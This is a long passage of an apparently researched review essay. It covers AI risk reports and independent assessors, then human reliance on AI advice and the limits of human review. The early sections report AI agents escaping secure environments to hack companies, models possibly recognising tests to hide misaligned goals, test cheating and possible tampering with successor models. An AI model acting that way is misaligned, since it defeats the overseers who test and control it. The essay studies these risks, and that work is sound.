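Anthropic's risk reports are among the most developed attempts. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 asks whether the model might, through its own misaligned actions, contribute to a catastrophe. (A *misaligned* model pursues ends that its developer did not intend.) The part of the argument that concerns the model's behaviour runs through three claims:

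| Claim | Support that Anthropic offers | What the support depends on |
|---|---|---|
| There was little reason to expect a dangerous model | Experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and the difficulty of producing a coherently or subtly misaligned model | The new model resembles the old ones |
| Tests found no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Findings from before release, and little sign that training had spoiled the tests | The tests would have caught such goals |
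| The model could not have undermined those tests | Its limited reliability on complex tasks, and an analysis of test recognition and realism | The model is not good enough at recognising tests and acting on it |

The argument depends mostly on the second claim, which is only as strong as the third. If the model could recognise the tests and adjust its behaviour, the clean results would have shown little. The third claim rests partly on the model not being capable enough to do this. That is reasonable to rely on for a given model, but less so for each more capable one, even if the models are equally honest.

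METR read an unredacted version and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It disagreed about how sensitive the tests were. The model might have recognised that it was being tested, which would have weakened the results. METR also noted some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, which suggested there might be more, and found several places where the reasoning should have been stronger. By then the public had been using Claude Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, which partly made up for these weaknesses. METR wrote that it would otherwise have been less confident.

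That reasoning is sensible for an outside reviewer, but it doesn't help a developer decide whether to release a model. A few weeks without apparent problems are also better evidence against frequent misbehaviour than against rare, concealed sabotage, which was the subject of the report.

Anthropic's own rating has since become less favourable. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), its first such exercise, put the risk at very low but not fully negligible in October 2025. The company's August 2026 report raised the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on it. A safety case can also be sound on paper while a safeguard it cites is not working. The commentary notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had failed to notice earlier,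 in a classifier that formed part of its defences against chemical and biological misuse.

### Who is allowed to check

The companies that write risk reports also want to sell the models, so the reports' value depends on whether anyone independent can examine the evidence. A small team from METR spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026 investigating the Hugging Face attack. That autumn, both Anthropic and OpenAI announced programmes that embed outside assessors in the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR staff received company equipment and a workspace. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, on narrower terms. Anthropic holds that evaluators should not own equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

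Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-like access in September. On 16 November OpenAI named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory. The terms are tighter than Anthropic's, and they differ from one assessor to the next. Those that Apollo and Transluce have described compare with METR's at Anthropic as follows:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
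|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, including internal tools | Six people for four months, on four agreed questions | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests |
| What the company can remove from reports | Non-public information, but it cannot veto publication | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and any result on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
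| What the assessor can disclose about the limits | Whether redactions affected its findings | How redactions affected its conclusions, and whether OpenAI declined to confirm something | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how that affected its conclusions |

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, though Transluce takes no payment and will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. METR's assignment at OpenAI looks broader. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks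 its role looks more like contract work than assessment.

Critics think OpenAI has retreated from Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher OpenAI had dismissed, called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

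The critics are right about the pledge. Conversations matter because an outsider with a fixed list of documents can check only what the company thought to include. Even so, OpenAI's terms give outsiders far more access than the old practice of testing a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

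Giving an outside assessor wide access doesn't guarantee that the public learns much. METR had extensive non-public data for its first assessment at Anthropic, which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but, to avoid helping competitors, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this and lists the kinds of evidence affected. Readers therefore know that the published reasoning is incomplete, but they can't reproduce the full reasoning and have to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

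The value of that exchange depends on METR's willingness to displease its host, which also decides whether to invite it back. METR's record so far is encouraging. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold, which a company would not have chosen to publish. Still, both companies admit assessors voluntarily and can stop. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* observes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a say in the company's governance, could have requested an outside review of the August report and did not.

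### The dispute over unreleased models

Outsiders know least about the models that companies keep to themselves, but AI agents can do damage from inside a company. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies.

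Whether developers can make their strongest unreleased models trustworthy is an open question, but some measurements support optimism. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more, and concluded that the details of training affect cheating a good deal. Gray Swan's tests of 20 models fit that conclusion, since GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable public models, had the lowest cheating rate. If one company can get the rate below 1%, high capability does not make a rate of 60% unavoidable.

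Pessimists can accept those figures and still worry. A more capable model may be better at recognising tests, which would make the same low rate of cheating weaker evidence of good behaviour. Each successful cheat may also do more harm and be harder to detect, so the overall danger can grow even if the rate stays flat. AISI adds that this kind of behaviour persists more than a year after researchers reported it. The pessimists have the better case on what can be demonstrated today, because the argument for trusting a very capable model still depends on the claim that it couldn't have fooled its testers. That doesn't settle whether better training could eventually make such a model trustworthy.

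OpenAI has treated the concern as serious. It says it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it also wants all developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing agreed levels of capability, starting with how well people can monitor a model. It has left open where the first level would be and how a developer would pass. It argues that the rules should apply to all developers because a laboratory that holds back alone may lose ground to its rivals.

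Keeping a model in-house protects the public from misuse but doesn't make the model safe. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were running inside OpenAI. Apollo Research argues that some of the worst risks may arise during internal use, for instance if a misaligned model tampered with its successor. An unreleased model also lacks the kind of public record that reassured METR about Claude Opus 4.6.

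Evidence from internal use could serve as a substitute. Apollo's pilot will examine whether tests can provoke OpenAI's models into subverting their safeguards, and whether the models have tried to do so in the company's everyday work. Low test scores would be more believable if the models behaved no worse at work than under test, but would have to be heavily discounted if they behaved worse. Transluce will also have access to at least one internal-only model, but its agreement forbids it to publish those findings.

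## Do people rely on AI as much as its performance warrants?

An AI system that performs well enough for its use can still do little good if people ignore it when it is right and follow it when it is wrong. Both errors are common in experiments, sometimes in the same people.

### People with AI, compared with either alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, which puts the average assisted person ahead of about 74% of unassisted people. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

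The result depended on who was better at the task. When the person was better, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues cite an experiment that gave people different tasks with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its verdicts. They classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule a machine.

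Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, a follow-up on generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find the studies and extract 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The second figure is based on 171 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone, and the agents may have misread some papers. Still, the two sets of studies barely overlap and show the same pattern, so better models have not removed the problem.

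The earlier experiments may underestimate how well people would do with practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reviews the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. In a typical study, people judged about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and without learning the right answers. A doctor who has used the same program for a year has had far more chance to learn its weaknesses, if she finds out which of its readings were wrong.

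### Accepting wrong answers

Over-reliance is easiest to see when the AI is always wrong. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, because language models trained mostly on text tend to invent answers to such questions. The model they used was wrong almost every time. Participants could say that they didn't know.

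In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. In a repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%. When no money was at stake, access to the AI cut correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have missed questions they would have got right without it.

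These figures show how people respond to bad advice, but not how often they receive it. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be called sensible delegation because the AI was nearly always wrong, but the participants didn't know that and could reasonably expect an AI to know the colour of a football shirt. Leading models such as GPT-5.5 often answered most of the questions correctly. Without money at stake, participants also lost nothing by answering wrongly.

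In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. In the second of these, people without AI declined 41% of the questions and got 27% right, which works out to a loss of half a cent per question. People with AI still guessed far too often despite the penalty. They declined 8%, got 16% right and lost 6 cents per question.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Their three experiments gave 1,372 people puzzles where the first answer that comes to mind is wrong, with help from an AI that was sometimes accurate and sometimes faulty. The difference in people's accuracy between the two cases was about as large as the difference between 70% and 31% correct. Using the AI also raised people's confidence, even when they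 were wrong. Surrender was more common among people who trusted AI more, enjoyed effortful thinking less, or scored lower on reasoning ability.

Surrender helps when the AI is right. In the same experiments, an accurate AI offset some of the harm from time pressure. But a faulty AI made people less accurate, with or without time pressure or rewards. Something similar happens to professionals. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which AI made consultants 25% faster at work it could do well. On a task just beyond the AI's abilities, consultants with AI were right 19 percentage points less often than those without it.

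Mistakes are harder to notice in open-ended work. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals at a large technology company use an AI agent that writes and runs code. They had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The instructions warned that the data did not record who had left. Without intervention, the agent made up a substitute for the missing records from some of the variables, then used the same variables to predict it. The resulting model is about 90% accurate but useless for predicting who will leave. Fifteen participants submitted a trained model, and 11 of those models contained this mistake.

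Participants who said beforehand that they trusted AI with such work were more confident in the result (a correlation of 0.68), but their work was no more complete or valid. Those who best understood their own analysis finished 30% of the task on average, compared with 76% for the others. The time limit explains part of this, since job applicants originally had several days for the same task. Even experts did not always understand their work, and three of the eight scored zero when Ma and colleagues asked about what they had built. The study is small and comes from one company, so Ma and colleagues treat it as a source of hypotheses.

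### Rejecting right answers

People also reject a lot of good advice. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right in 75% of cases. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all cases and incorrect advice in 9.7%, so they rejected about 28% of the good advice and 39% of the bad. They could tell the two apart slightly, but they got only 64% of cases right, compared with the 75% they would have got right by accepting all the advice. The radiologists whose records Huang and colleagues used also gave the AI's predictions too little weight.

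Whether people rely too much or too little on AI seems to depend partly on how sure they are of their own answer. Jones and colleagues, who had students discuss reasoning questions with an AI assistant, ran further experiments in which students did not find out the right answers. When the assistant argued against the answer a student was least sure of, it persuaded the student about 89% of the time. When it argued against a correct answer that the student was most sure of, it succeeded less than half the time. This would explain why people deferred readily to AI on obscure film details while radiologists were more reluctant to, although the studies differ in many other ways.

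### Two ways to lose

Over-reliance is usually defined as accepting wrong advice, which can make results hard to interpret. When people with AI do worse than the AI alone, they would have done better by following it more. Yet most of their mistakes may consist of following it when it was wrong, which counts as over-reliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) resolves this contradiction by separating how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it.

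They define a person's *reliance level* as the share of disagreements in which she follows the AI. Suppose the doctor and her X-ray program disagree about 100 scans, 50 from a new machine and 50 from an old one. The program is right on 45 of the new machine's scans and 15 of the old one's, and the doctor is right on the rest. She would get 60 right by always following the program and 40 by never following it. She would do best by following it on the new machine's scans and overruling it on the old one's, which gets 80 right, so the appropriate reliance level is 50%.

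In practice she follows the program on 40 of the new machine's scans and 30 of the old one's, and picks them more or less at random. On average she gets 60 right, which is 20 fewer than the best policy. Someone who also followed the program 70 times but chose the occasions perfectly would follow it on all 50 of the new machine's scans and 20 of the others, and get 72 right. The doctor's 20 lost scans therefore have two causes:

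- *Reliance loss*: following the program too often costs her 8 scans (80 − 72).
- *Discrimination loss*: following it on the wrong scans costs her 12 (72 − 60).

Urging her to be more sceptical could backfire. If she followed the program on 30 of the new machine's scans and 20 of the old one's, her reliance level would be exactly right, but she would read only 56 scans correctly. She needs to know that the program performs poorly on the old machine's scans.

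Guo and colleagues need four things for this calculation: the person's answer before seeing the AI's advice, the AI's answer, the person's final decision, and the correct answer. A hospital could collect all four by having its doctors read old scans with known diagnoses, first alone and then with the AI.

### When the AI repeats what a person already knows

AI advice can also mislead people who trust it to a sensible degree, if they forget that the AI has looked at the same evidence they have. Suppose a doctor initially thinks a tumour and a harmless mark are equally likely. A shadow on the scan favours a tumour by 3 to 1, but an older scan shows that the mark has not changed for years, which favours a harmless mark by 6 to 1. Together these give odds of 3 to 6 for a tumour, or a 33% chance. The AI has seen only the shadow, and it also reports 3 to 1 for a tumour. If she treats that report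 as new evidence, she counts the shadow twice, gets odds of 9 to 6, or a 60% chance, and wrongly concludes that a tumour is more likely than not.

Suppose she halves the weight she gives the program, which in this kind of calculation means taking the square root of its odds. The result is about 5.2 to 6, or 46%, so she keeps her original view. She has undervalued the program as a source of information, but this partly cancels her other mistake.

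Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, turn this into a general model of a choice between two answers. They measure evidence by the logarithm of its odds, so that independent pieces of evidence add up. Let H be the person's evidence, A the AI's, and β the weight she gives the AI. A person who ignores the overlap chooses according to whether

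H + β × A

is positive or negative. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that she already has. If she allowed for it correctly and gave the AI its proper weight, consulting the AI would never make her less accurate on average, and she would do at least as well as the AI alone. In the model, any loss comes from how she combines the evidence.

If she ignores the overlap, the best arrangement depends on how good the AI is. For a person who is right 76% of the time on her own, the formulas of Kong and colleagues give these ranges:

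| Overlap | Weight on AI | Person alone is best if the AI's accuracy is | Team is best if it is | AI alone is best if it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | full | (never) | below 81.6% | above 81.6% |
| 50% | half | (never) | below 80.0% | above 80.0% |
| 90% | full | below 73.6% | 73.6% to 76.8% | above 76.8% |
| 90% | half | below 70.8% | 70.8% to 76.6% | above 76.6% |

Double-counting makes the team worse than the person alone only if the overlap λ is greater than 1 − β/2, so the less weight β a person gives the AI, the more overlap she can tolerate. Above that threshold, a somewhat better AI can even lower her accuracy, because it gives her more evidence to count twice. But the loss is small in this example. With 90% overlap, even the most harmful AI lowers her accuracy by only about 0.9 percentage points at full weight and 0.2 at half weight. Giving a strong AI too little weight can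 easily lose her more accuracy than that. Kong and colleagues also recommend training AI to notice what people miss, because this would reduce the overlap.

They applied the model to ChatBench, an experiment in which 643 online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning with help from one of two AI models. The analysis covers the 315 workers who recorded their own answers before seeing the AI's. Their accuracy rose from 61% to 82% with the AI's help, but they gave its evidence only about 29% of the ideal weight.

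With GPT-4o, the stronger model, workers were right 85.1% of the time, but GPT-4o alone was right 88.4% of the time. With Llama-3.1-8b, workers scored 79.5% and the AI alone 78.7%, a difference too small to show which was better. Kong and colleagues then simulated a rule that settled each disagreement by picking the answer more likely to be right, given the worker's stated confidence and the AI's record on that question. The rule picked GPT-4o's answer in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the workers, and would have raised accuracy by 2.6 points. With Llama, the rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers, probably because they could read the AI's reasoning, which the rule did not use.

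Giving the AI a quarter of the ideal weight did little harm because a different weight often leads to the same answer. The low weight may also partly reflect missing information, since Kong and colleagues estimated the strength of the AI's evidence from up to 50 attempts at each question, while a worker saw only one. The workers' caution did not protect them from double-counting, since the estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama.

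Both AI systems date from 2024 and current ones are far stronger, so the 2.6 points can't be used to estimate what people lose today. In the model, if the AI keeps improving, people who ignore overlap eventually do worse than the AI alone, even if they give its evidence full weight.

### Which remedies work

Researchers have tried many ways of improving reliance, but they measured different things, so the results below cannot be ranked on one scale. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the newer tests, in which 418 people in Britain saw 15 verdicts by an AI that looks for skin cancer.

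| Remedy | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Explanations | No significant effect in the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues; correct handling of advice rose from 61.8% to 63.9% in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* |
| Stating the AI's confidence | No significant effect in the 2024 analysis |
| Disclosing limitations | Trust matched performance on individual cases more closely, as Ventura and colleagues found |
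| Answering before seeing the advice | Less over-reliance in earlier experiments that Ventura and colleagues cite |
| Feedback on right answers | A consistently wrong assistant misled 21% of students instead of 48%, as Jones and colleagues found |
| Paying for accuracy | Correct answers rose by 5.5 to 7.3 points when the AI was wrong, as Marcoccia and colleagues found |

Explanations can raise people's accuracy without making them better at judging when the AI is right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested an AI that drew on several kinds of data. Participants who saw both its explanations and a separate verdict for each kind of data handled 66.9% of cases correctly. They were no better than other participants at telling good advice from bad, but they agreed with the AI more often. That helps if the AI is right three times in four, but would hurt if it were usually wrong. In Guo and colleagues'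 terms, showing both reduced reliance loss but not discrimination loss.

Explanations may be more useful to people who can find out whether the AI was right. In Berger and colleagues' analysis of the older experiments, people who had explanations but no feedback did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, while people who had both did 0.30 better. Only 24 comparisons had both, and the range of plausible values for that result includes zero. None of the experiments varied only feedback, so other differences between the studies could be responsible. The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues also links explanations with larger gains over unaided people, but it has the same weakness.

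Specific disclosure helped people match their trust to the AI's performance. Ventura and colleagues told one group that slightly rotating or blurring a picture could change the AI's verdict a great deal, even though the skin was the same. Groups that saw only examples of confident or unconfident verdicts did not match their trust any better. Which set of pictures people saw mattered much more than what they had been told. Their judgement did not improve over the 15 cases, perhaps because they never learned the true diagnoses. The study recorded only people's ratings, so it doesn't show whether they would have acted on the AI's advice.

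Making people answer before they consult the AI counters over-reliance by giving them a view of their own to defend. For the same reason, it is unlikely to fix under-reliance. The ChatBench workers all answered first, and they still overruled GPT-4o too often.

Feedback has the best experimental support, because Jones and colleagues assigned it at random. Students had four conversations with an assistant that was always right or always wrong. In a fifth, it argued against a correct answer that the students were, on average, 95% sure of. Students who had learned the right answer after each conversation mostly resisted the assistant that had always been wrong. But when the assistant had always been right, 67% of them accepted its first wrong answer, compared with 38% of students without feedback. Their trust was reasonable given the assistant's perfect record, but they couldn't tell from that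 record what kind of question it would get wrong.

Paying people for accuracy made them more careful, but those using a faulty AI still did far worse than people without it. Shaw and Nave combined payment with feedback and also found that a faulty AI reduced accuracy. Payment gives people a reason to check the AI's answers, but it doesn't help them identify which ones are wrong.

The doctor therefore needs feedback that shows the program's results separately for each machine. She can learn where to overrule it by practising with this feedback on past scans whose diagnoses are known. The hospital can also spare her that decision by giving the program the new machine's scans and her the old machine's. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI did better together in experiments that divided the work between them, though this too is only a correlation.

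### Is calibrated trust the right goal?

In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) think researchers apply the idea of calibration far beyond the problems it suits. They imagine a hiker at a fork in a trail with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool correctly reports that the left path is shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker was right to believe the tool, but waiting or turning back might have been wiser.

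They argue that calibration assumes someone can say whether the AI's answer was correct, that the person's goals stay the same, and that the options are known. They call such problems *small-world* problems and accept that calibration is useful for them. In a *large-world* problem, people may not know the options or what could happen, and talking to the AI may change what they want. The hard part is then working out what to decide, which a measure of how often people accept advice doesn't capture. The data-science task supports this point. The participants' main problem was deciding whether data that left out departures could predict them at all, and many let the agent decide that for them.

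A more careful definition of calibration, such as the one from Guo and colleagues, works only after someone has settled the goals, the options and the value of each outcome, as Benk and Sokol point out. But calibration still applies to their example of the hiker, who had good reason to trust the tool about distance and none to trust it about safety in a storm. Lee and See's idea of specificity, that trust should apply to particular functions, covers this case. Many failures in open-ended problems happen the same way, when people take a correct answer to one question as the answer to another.

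People facing large-world problems still have to decide how far to rely on AI, and its error rate on the parts they can check is useful evidence. The criticism is stronger when they can't check any part. If someone talks to a chatbot about whether to change careers and comes away wanting a different life, nobody can score the advice as right or wrong. It makes more sense to ask, as Benk and Sokol propose, whether the person considered the options and goals that mattered to them.

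## Can human review make up for what a system lacks?

When an AI system isn't reliable enough for a job, the usual remedy is to have a person check its work. How much this helps depends on the share of errors the person catches. Suppose the hospital's booking agent addresses 1 email in 100 to the wrong patient, and the hospital can tolerate 1 in 1,000. A clerk who reads every email before it goes out must catch 90% of the wrong ones. If she catches half, 1 email in 200 still reaches the wrong patient. If she catches 14%, the rate only falls to 1 in 116.

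To catch 90%, the clerk needs enough time for each email and enough knowledge to recognise a wrong address. She needs information that doesn't come from the agent, such as the patient's own file, because the agent's summary of its work may repeat its mistake. She needs the authority to stop an email without being penalised for holding up the queue. She also needs to see errors often enough to keep looking for them. If she reads 50 emails a day and the agent gets 1 in 1,000 wrong, she will see a real error about once a month. If any one of these conditions is missing, a check that seemed worthwhile when it was planned can fail.

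### The permission-prompt experiment

Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, by default asked its users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how well people do this kind of review. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. (Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.)

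Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic also ran the same commands past its automated check, an AI classifier that blocks risky actions, and it stopped 937 of them, or 89%. The published counts imply this breakdown:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked the command | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check missed. If Anthropic had used both the testers and the check, the share of dangerous commands stopped would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

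Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's refusal rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, but the later figure may also include more people who click through prompts quickly, since they reach the fiftieth sooner. Fatigue can't be the main problem, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

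Anthropic was testing a change to its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a file was ruined. People guarding their own code are probably more careful, but they would have to be more than six times as careful to match the automated check.

Records of real use suggest that users don't review permission prompts carefully. Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts. This is weak evidence by itself, since most prompts concern harmless commands that users are right to approve. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of single actions. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts.

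Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because an AI model graded the harm and people who choose different modes may give the agent different work.

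### Watching instead of approving

Users can also let the agent run and interrupt it when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any approvals about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of the agent's stretches of work, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times.

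Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users still supervise the agent but do it differently. It also gives other possible explanations: experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and new users may have had less reason to interrupt because the default settings steered them towards approving each step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reads the figures less favourably, as showing that users give the agent more freedom without intervening much more.

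Many interruptions have little to do with catching mistakes. In 32% of cases, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, but in 17% they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% because they already had enough help to carry on alone. To show that experienced users supervise better, Anthropic would need to compare how much harm new and experienced users fail to prevent on similar tasks.

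The testers stopped so few dangerous commands that I doubt experienced users lose much by giving up approvals. Whether they gain from watching depends on the work. A programmer can interrupt a bad edit, undo it, and test the finished code before anyone uses it, but the hospital's clerk can't stop an email that has already been sent. People also seem to be less involved as the work gets harder. Among actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, 87% of those on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% of those on the most complex.

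### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

The testers had a tedious job and nothing at stake. Radiologists have years of training, and they can examine the image for themselves. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 of them to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was the work of a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. A review article, *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

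| Radiologist's experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Competence clearly helped, but even the most experienced group of radiologists got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong. The rarity of errors can't explain this, since nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong. The radiologists also had independent information and full authority to disagree, but they may not have formed their own judgement before seeing the machine's suggestion.

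The table probably overstates the damage. It compares good advice with bad advice, so part of each gap may come from the good advice helping. The suggestions were also simulated, and the radiologists' behaviour might change after months of using a real product and learning how it fails.

Later reviews report similar results in other specialties. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays, including experts, followed incorrect AI advice even after being told the system was unreliable. In pathology, an AI assistant improved performance overall but misled readers on hard cases.

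*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked trainee radiologists why they had revised their assessments after seeing the AI's output. Some who changed a rating had looked again and found something they had missed, while others trusted the AI more than themselves. Those who changed only their confidence did so mainly because they trusted the AI. If a hospital used these trainees as a second check on the AI, some of their assessments would just repeat the AI's output.

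One way to avoid this is to keep the AI's reading separate from the radiologist's. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* lists three ways to use AI in screening: as an independent reader in place of one of two radiologists, as a tool for sorting cases by risk, or as an aid that radiologists consult before deciding. Only the first leaves the radiologist's initial judgement unaffected by the AI. Someone must still settle disagreements, but that person at least knows that the two readings differ.

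### Lawyers and invented cases

Lawyers have a formal duty to check AI's work. One of the most common failures, in which a language model invents a court case, is easy to check for because anyone with access to a legal database can look the case up. In 2023 a judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. The American Bar Association told lawyers in Formal Opinion 512, issued in 2024, to verify AI output to a degree that suits the tool and the task. New York's courts went further with a model rule, available to judges since June 2026, that requires anyone filing a document to "carefully review" it and make sure it contains no fictitious cases.

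AI-invented cases kept appearing in legal filings. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, had reached 2,334 cases of AI hallucination by 23 November 2026. According to Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, most involve people representing themselves, who may not know that AI invents cases or have access to a commercial legal database.

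Lawyers have fewer excuses. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found in court records that the one they offer is lack of time. In a sample of 114 lawyers' cases published by Stanford CIS, a centre for research on law and technology, the lawyers overwhelmingly worked alone or in small firms. That is consistent with a lack of time, but small firms are so common in American law that they would make up much of any sample.

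The number of cases Charlotin logged fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He mostly credits better AI models and tools, and he doesn't think the total is large, all things considered. If he is right, the improvement came mostly from the systems, not from the people checking them. Tests by Liu and colleagues give some reason for caution about his explanation, because a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o invented or misnamed 1.23% of the cases it cited, while the newer GPT-5.1 did so for 6.57%. But they tested no models released after late 2025, so their results don't rule out a real improvement since then.

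The count also covers only the errors that courts notice, and invented cases are the easiest kind to notice. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, distinguishes errors that are present in a document, such as a false quotation, from omissions, such as a binding decision that the AI failed to mention. A careful reader can catch a false quotation by comparing it with its source. But nothing in the document points to a missing decision, so however carefully the lawyer reads it, she can find the omission only by redoing the research she delegated.

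Academic publishing has a similar problem, but without the sanctions. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 references to works that don't exist. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

### Article 14 and its critics

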